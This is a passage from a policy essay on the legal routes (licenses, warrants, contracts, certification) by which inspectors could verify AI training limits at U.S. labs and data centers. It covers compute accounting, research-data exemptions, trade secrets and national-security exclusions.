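The start-up could also destroy evidence while it waits. To prevent this, Article X would let officials watch the building and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. American police can sometimes secure a building while they seek a warrant, if they have good reason to suspect a crime. Searching everyone who leaves, with no evidence against them, would be much harder to defend.

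Under a contract, the Iowa operator accepts an inspection clause in return for government business. If it then refuses to admit inspectors, the government can end the contract or sue. A judge might order the operator to let them in, but the lawsuit could take months, and the operator might decide it would rather lose the contract than open the building.

The start-up has made no such promise. Its agreement with the cloud company may allow an audit of its account, though Lu notes that accepting such terms counts as consent only if they are clear and specific enough. In any case, an audit of the account wouldn't give anyone the right to enter the office.

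### If research data is off limits

The chemical weapons act exempts research data from inspection unless the convention requires access to it. This exemption is modest for a chemical plant, where inspectors mainly need production and shipping records. In an AI lab, nearly all the training logs, experimental code and test results are research data. If Congress copied the exemption and the treaty didn't clearly require access to these records, inspectors could count the chips but would struggle to find out what the company was doing with them.

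They could still calculate whether a data center had enough unverified computing capacity for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that adds up all the work the center's chips could have done and subtracts the work that inspectors have verified.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million, then 300,000 remain unexplained. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

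300,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold for licensing a model. The unexplained chip-hours would provide less than half of that, so the operator couldn't have trained such a model on them in that month. It could reach the threshold by hiding the same amount each month for three months, or by combining that amount from each of three data centers. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total across sites.

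Verifying the hours is the difficult part, because somebody has to check what the chips were doing. One method is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Another is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that they can still be used to answer users' questions but can't easily be combined for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this could work without access to the company's code. An exemption for research data might therefore be tolerable in a treaty that limited only large training runs.

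It would defeat a treaty with broader aims. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to enforce limits on how companies refine their models after initial training and on how much research AI systems can do by themselves. Whether a company has broken either limit depends on what its experiments are for. Scher thinks a ban on AI research would be hard to verify, even with interviews and embedded auditors.

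Congress could write a narrower exemption. The treaty could list the logs that inspectors need, and the company could let them read those logs on its premises while hiding unrelated details, as in ordinary managed access. But the company would help decide which details were unrelated, so the inspectors would need a way to challenge its choices.

### What an inspector could steal

AI companies worry about losing two kinds of secrets. The first is the model itself, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The second is knowledge of how to build it, such as a training method that an expert could remember after reading a few pages. Inspectors can do most of the proposed jobs without handling the weights, but they can't read research logs without learning something about the methods. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because it only stops them from changing the documents.

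Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would make little difference to secrecy, because governments can already steal AI secrets by hacking companies or bribing staff. This argument may help persuade a government to accept inspections, but it is weaker for a company, which can improve its defenses against hackers but would have to let the inspector in. A company may also worry more about its competitors than about the Chinese government.

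The job market adds to the risk that secrets will leak. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had spent a year inside one lab would be an attractive hire for another. Banning inspectors from working for AI companies for several years after they leave would help protect secrets, but would make it even harder to recruit people who understand what they are reading.

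Harack and colleagues focus on military and state secrets. They expect that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could usually protect commercial information too. That seems reasonable for monitoring equipment that reports only whether a company has kept to a limit, but less so for an inspector who reads the company's files.

An AI inspection law should probably include a right to compensation like the one in the chemical weapons act. A company whose main asset is a secret training method would have a strong reason to fight a license that gave it no remedy.

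### If the leading labs are excluded

A national security exclusion in an AI treaty, like those the United States has for nuclear and chemical inspections, could cover the companies that inspectors most need to visit. A leading lab may sell its models to the military or intelligence agencies. Even if it doesn't, officials could argue that its most capable models are important to national security.

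The nuclear exclusion does little harm, because inspections in the United States were never mainly meant to find weapons. But an AI treaty that limited training everywhere would lose much of its purpose if the largest American labs were exempt, and China could exempt its own labs on the same grounds.

The proposals differ in how they handle military and other sensitive AI work. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military use. A private lab that sells a model to the Pentagon would presumably remain covered for its other work. Article VII keeps sensitive data centers within the treaty but lets inspectors treat them differently. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring hardware without revealing its exact location, since a military may not want rivals to know where its chips are.

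Congress could exclude only particular activities or rooms and leave the rest of the company open to inspectors, as the government did at the naval fuel plant in Lynchburg. This is harder with software, because the same chips can work on a secret project in the morning and a commercial one in the afternoon. The company would probably need to set aside chips for secret work.

The treaty could also cap the number of chips a country may exclude from inspection. If a country had a million chips and excluded 200,000, inspectors could account for all the others and still know nothing about a fifth of the total. A cap of 20,000 would reduce that share to 2 percent, though 20,000 chips could still be enough for a very large training run. Governments might reject any cap, but without one, other countries would have little idea how much the inspections had missed.

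### The case for each route, and for combining them

Licenses work better than warrants where inspectors need to return often. The company knows its duties in advance, the regulator already knows the building, and refusing entry has consequences before anyone goes to court. Large data centers suit licensing because they are expensive, hard to move and fairly easy to find. A license could also provide better information, since operators would have to report chips and large customers even when no inspection was planned.

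The best argument for warrants is that they can reach a company that has hidden its work. A judge would also decide whether to allow a search, which should make it easier to defend in court and may reassure companies that fear harassment. Congress could pass a warrant law without first deciding who needs permission to develop AI. The law would need to avoid the chemical act's requirement of a criminal warrant for challenge inspections.

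Warrants could work especially well with a proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They want unusual patterns of computing to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because countries are often reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful ally. If a published rule required a visit after any unexplained use of more than a certain amount of power, the government could cite it in an American court as a neutral reason for choosing the site.

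Contracts could get international inspectors in soonest, because they wouldn't have to wait for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators, and an agreement could let international inspectors join them. The companies could test which records inspectors need and how well managed access protects their secrets. Contracts would also be a good way to try whole-lab inspection, which would face serious constitutional objections if the government imposed it. But a company that wanted to break the rules could leave the agreement, so contracts are better for learning how to inspect than for catching violations.

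Licenses, warrants and contracts would work fairly well together. Congress could license large data centers, provide warrants for every other site and for licensees that keep refusing inspectors, and leave deeper access to research to contracts at first. Under their licenses, data centers would produce the usage records that officials need to get a warrant for an undeclared office. If inspectors turned out to need certain research logs, Congress could later add those logs to the license. The Additional Protocol's mix of licenses and warrants leaves it unclear whether an NRC licensee can refuse a visit, so Congress should specify in an AI law whether licensees can refuse.

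Trager and colleagues propose a different kind of combination, in which a country is certified only if it has adequate laws and enforces them. Participating countries could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries or to import products that relied on AI from them. Countries could also be required to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified themselves, so that enforcement would happen by default and no government would have to organize it each time.

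Certification would avoid several of the legal problems. An American official would conduct the inspection under American law, which would remove most of the objection to foreigners searching private property. Company secrets would stay with the national regulator. Trager and colleagues emphasize this advantage because some countries might use international monitoring to obtain a rival's technology. The threat of losing foreign markets would also give Congress a reason to pass a licensing or warrant law.

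The model proposed by Trager and colleagues would usually keep international inspectors out of private labs. The international organization would monitor companies directly for countries that want this service, mainly to help those that lack the expertise. The United States would have little need for it, so other governments would depend on the American regulator's account of American companies. They might doubt that account most when a leading lab was under suspicion.

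The organization could ask to join a random sample of the national regulator's inspections. At a licensed data center, the regulator could bring the international inspectors along under the terms of the license. At other sites, the warrant would have to name them. The inspectors would see only a few buildings each year, but the regulator wouldn't know in advance which inspections they would join.

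Trade sanctions would also be harder to use against the United States than against a smaller country. Many countries rely on American chips and AI services, and giving them up could hurt those countries more than the American companies. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version of their system could unravel if a few key markets left. If the United States refused to let anyone check its labs, the other members would have to decide whether to give up American AI or certify the country anyway.
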